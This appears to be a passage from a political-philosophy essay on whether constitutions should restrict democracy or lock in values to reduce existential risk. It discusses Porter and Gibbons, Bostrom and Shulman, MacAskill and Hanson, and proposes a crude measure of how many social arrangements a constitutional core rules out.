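Porter and Gibbons start from Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their place in society or which generation they belong to. Rawls thought these people would insist on equal political liberty. Porter and Gibbons reply that these people would also worry about existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that permanently destroys humanity's capacity for justice and for pursuing a good life. Democracies have at least three weaknesses in dealing with this risk: most voters know little about it, they have little reason to correct their biases, and politicians who want to be re-elected favour quick benefits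 over distant ones. Another system might do better, such as one that gives knowledgeable voters more influence or chooses legislators by lot. Since nobody knows which system is best, Porter and Gibbons want to permit experiments with non-democratic governments that respect all the other basic liberties. They claim only that existential risk gives some reason to drop the requirement of an equal vote, and accept that other considerations may outweigh it.

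It is hard to dispute the argument's claim that no core should include a guarantee that greatly raises the chance of extinction. But the evidence that democracies are especially weak is thin, and Porter and Gibbons themselves think most existing dictatorships would also have been unprepared for a much deadlier version of COVID-19.

Their definition also counts a permanent, inescapable tyranny as an existential catastrophe. They cite Toby Ord's estimate that total existential risk over the next century is about one in six. Suppose a non-democratic system would halve this to one in twelve, but would add a chance r of becoming such a tyranny. The total risk would be 1/12 + (11/12)r, which is below one in six only if r is less than 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Founders would need good evidence that r would be that low over a century under rulers who don't answer to all voters, especially if machines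 enforced the rulers' orders.

Someone must also be able to stop an experiment. If only knowledgeable voters may judge whether rule by knowledgeable voters has worked, people without a vote can't end it. A core could allow such an experiment for a fixed term and have it lapse unless the whole adult population voted to renew it. This would preserve an equal vote on the most important decision, whether to continue. An elected parliament could likewise give a specialist agency authority over dangerous pathogens for ten years and take it back if the agency failed.

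### Who protects pluralism?

Preventing catastrophe may require somebody to watch everyone else. Bostrom and Shulman think that society may need institutions that can regulate dangerous AI inventions early on. They also fear that unregulated competition would override the values of existing voters in favour of whatever reproduces fastest. They would let society monitor any computer, including private ones, that could house digital minds.

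Hanson warned that a central enforcer with powers like these could impose its own values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he accepts that free competition might also stop values from changing, by gradually leaving only those best suited to spreading. MacAskill wants institutions that limit this competition, but Hanson guesses that values would converge much faster with such institutions than without them. He suspects that many people favour regulation because they believe they know the best values and fear that those values would lose in open competition.

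Hanson offers this as a guess. Competition between armed states or self-copying minds might destroy variety faster than any regulator. His warning applies most strongly to a body with a vague purpose. Outsiders can check the work of an agency whose task is to stop people from building a plague, but an agency that must protect pluralism has to decide which cultures are too large, which are too persuasive and which deserve help, and it can justify almost any intervention.

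Bostrom and Shulman suggest ways to limit the watchers. An AI inspector could search a private computer, report any crime and then erase its memory of everything else, and anyone could examine its source code. Several groups in society would jointly supervise automated security forces. These measures would protect privacy better than a human police force could. But the inspector would still look for whatever the law specified, and a government could add "planning an illegal opposition party" to the list. The list of things that inspectors may search for therefore needs as much protection as free speech.

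### People who want a closed way of life

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill hopes that if some values must be locked in, they will be open-minded, ecumenical and morally exploratory. Schliesser replies that keeping a plurality of values differs from accepting deep moral disagreement, which means tolerating people who are closed-minded or refuse to take moral risks. He also observes that MacAskill and his allies propose to legislate for humanity without anyone's authority. He expects people who feel that nobody has noticed their objections to be indignant and to resist. In the book review *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, Stein adds that future generations may come to regret an open society, but still thinks that keeping their possibilities open is the most prudent way to respect their autonomy.

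A thin core offers these people quite a lot. It doesn't require anyone to be open-minded. Members of a strict community may ignore the news, refuse to use AI, obey their elders in everything and never vote, and the community may expel those who break its rules. The core also protects them from a majority that wants to modernise them, which a traditional minority in a fast-changing society would probably need.

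Children are the difficult case. Amish parents in Wisconsin refused to send their children to school after the eighth grade, when most were about 14, and in 1972 the US Supreme Court let them keep the children at home. Justice William Douglas objected that the court had considered the parents' wishes but not the children's. A guarantee of schooling until 18 would make this way of life very hard to continue. A guarantee that every child learns to read, hears from outsiders that other lives are possible, and knows how to leave would interfere much less, and would still give children a right to leave that they could use.

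Some people will not accept this offer. If they believe that God requires the whole society to obey one law for ever, being allowed to obey it among themselves will not satisfy them, and neutral arguments probably won't persuade them. The core prevents every other group from imposing its own permanent law on them, but they may regard even a fair contest between truth and error as a defeat.

### Even a good settlement

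They are right that even the thinnest core forbids something important, which is settling any question permanently. Suppose that after a century of debate nearly everyone agrees that people should never kill animals for food. The core lets them ban it and lets every later generation keep the ban, but it doesn't let them bind people who might later disagree. Good laws, like the guarantees, face a small risk of being lost each year. These risks add up, so even a law that is exactly right would probably not last 1,000 years.

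How much this matters depends on whether openness is meant to be temporary or permanent. MacAskill presents viatopia as a halfway stage, which suggests that a society could close some questions once it had good enough answers. Bostrom and Shulman similarly advise against making many permanent choices early, especially ones that might remove the will to reverse them, and want the long-term future to depend on the results of careful reflection.

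A commenter on MacAskill's essay on the Forethought website prefers a viatopia "all the way down", a society that would never treat its answer to how it should live as final, even after aeons. The commenter worries that a society might settle on something that looked magnificent to its members but was narrow in ways their own limitations kept them from seeing.

In the earlier model of losing and repairing guarantees, locking in an arrangement did better than leaving it open only if the chance that it was a mistake was below one in six. So the case for locking in an arrangement grows as people become more confident in it, and the fact that people are generally fallible is not enough to refute that case.

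But reflection that gives people good reasons to be more confident should also make them less likely to change their minds foolishly. Suppose the yearly chance of abandoning a good arrangement falls from the model's 0.1 per cent to 0.001 per cent, and the chance of recovering it stays the same. People then spend only 0.2 per cent of the time without it, so locking it in is worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake is below 0.2 per cent. Societies with better reasons for confidence therefore have less to gain from locking an arrangement in.

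A society can also become confident for bad reasons. People may agree because they all consult the same AI adviser, or because those who disagreed have left. The best check is to let critics keep trying to change people's minds, and a society that rules out further revision loses that check when it most wants to rely on the answer. This favours keeping decisions open to revision for as long as anyone can usefully plan, although it doesn't prove that no society could know enough to stop.

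### Measuring thickness

Every core rules out some social arrangements, so it would help to measure how many. A core's thickness could be the share of arrangements on a fixed list that it makes impossible for the society as a whole.

Philosophers have met the same problems with counting when they measure freedom. The simplest method counts a person's options, but the total depends on how one divides them up. Schmidt notes that a choice of two wine cellars gives someone more freedom than a choice of two bottles. Most theorists also give more weight to better options, and some value variety. The list of arrangements should therefore contain clearly different ones, and the people who draft the core shouldn't write the list alone. Each large group in society could nominate an arrangement that it would hate to lose.

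The table uses an invented list of ten arrangements. It adds the five candidate guarantees first, then four common additions, and shows only the arrangements that each one newly rules out.

| Guarantee | What it newly rules out | Total out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Power to remove rulers | A hereditary monarch with full powers; an AI ruler whose mandate never ends | 2 |
| Freedom to criticise and organise | A state church that jails its critics | 3 |
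| Right to leave | A sealed society that lets nobody out | 4 |
| Dispersed power | Nothing new, since the monarch is already excluded | 4 |
| Procedure for amendments | An unrepealable ban on killing animals for food | 5 |
| Comfortable income for everyone | A low-tax society that pays only a subsistence income | 6 |
| Schooling to a national standard until 18 | A country of strict farming communities that teach their own children | 7 |
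| Religiously neutral state | A state church that tolerates its critics | 8 |
| Private ownership of newspapers and other businesses | A society that holds all property in common | 9 |

People have defended each of the last four guarantees as a precondition of democracy. Together they allow only one arrangement, a secular market economy with high taxes and generous public services. Many drafters would already live somewhere like that, so they might not notice how much they had excluded.

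Dispersed power is worth including because it rules out no additional arrangements, and the subtraction test showed that correction fails without it. The right to leave rules out one arrangement, the sealed society, which few people would want to live in unless they ran it. The amendment procedure is the most serious restriction of the five, because it rules out permanent laws that many thoughtful people might want.

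These totals apply to a whole society. Adults who join a community voluntarily have far more choice. They can live under a hereditary abbot, follow an AI's every instruction or swear never to eat meat, as long as nobody jails them for dissent or stops them from leaving.

The measure is crude because it treats the loss of a religious way of life as equal to the loss of a tax policy. It works better for comparing two versions of one guarantee than for ranking whole constitutions. For example, guaranteeing everyone a comfortable income rules out one arrangement on the list, while a ban on political retaliation plus a subsistence floor rules out none. If both versions would stop a government from starving its critics into silence, the founders should choose the ban and the floor.
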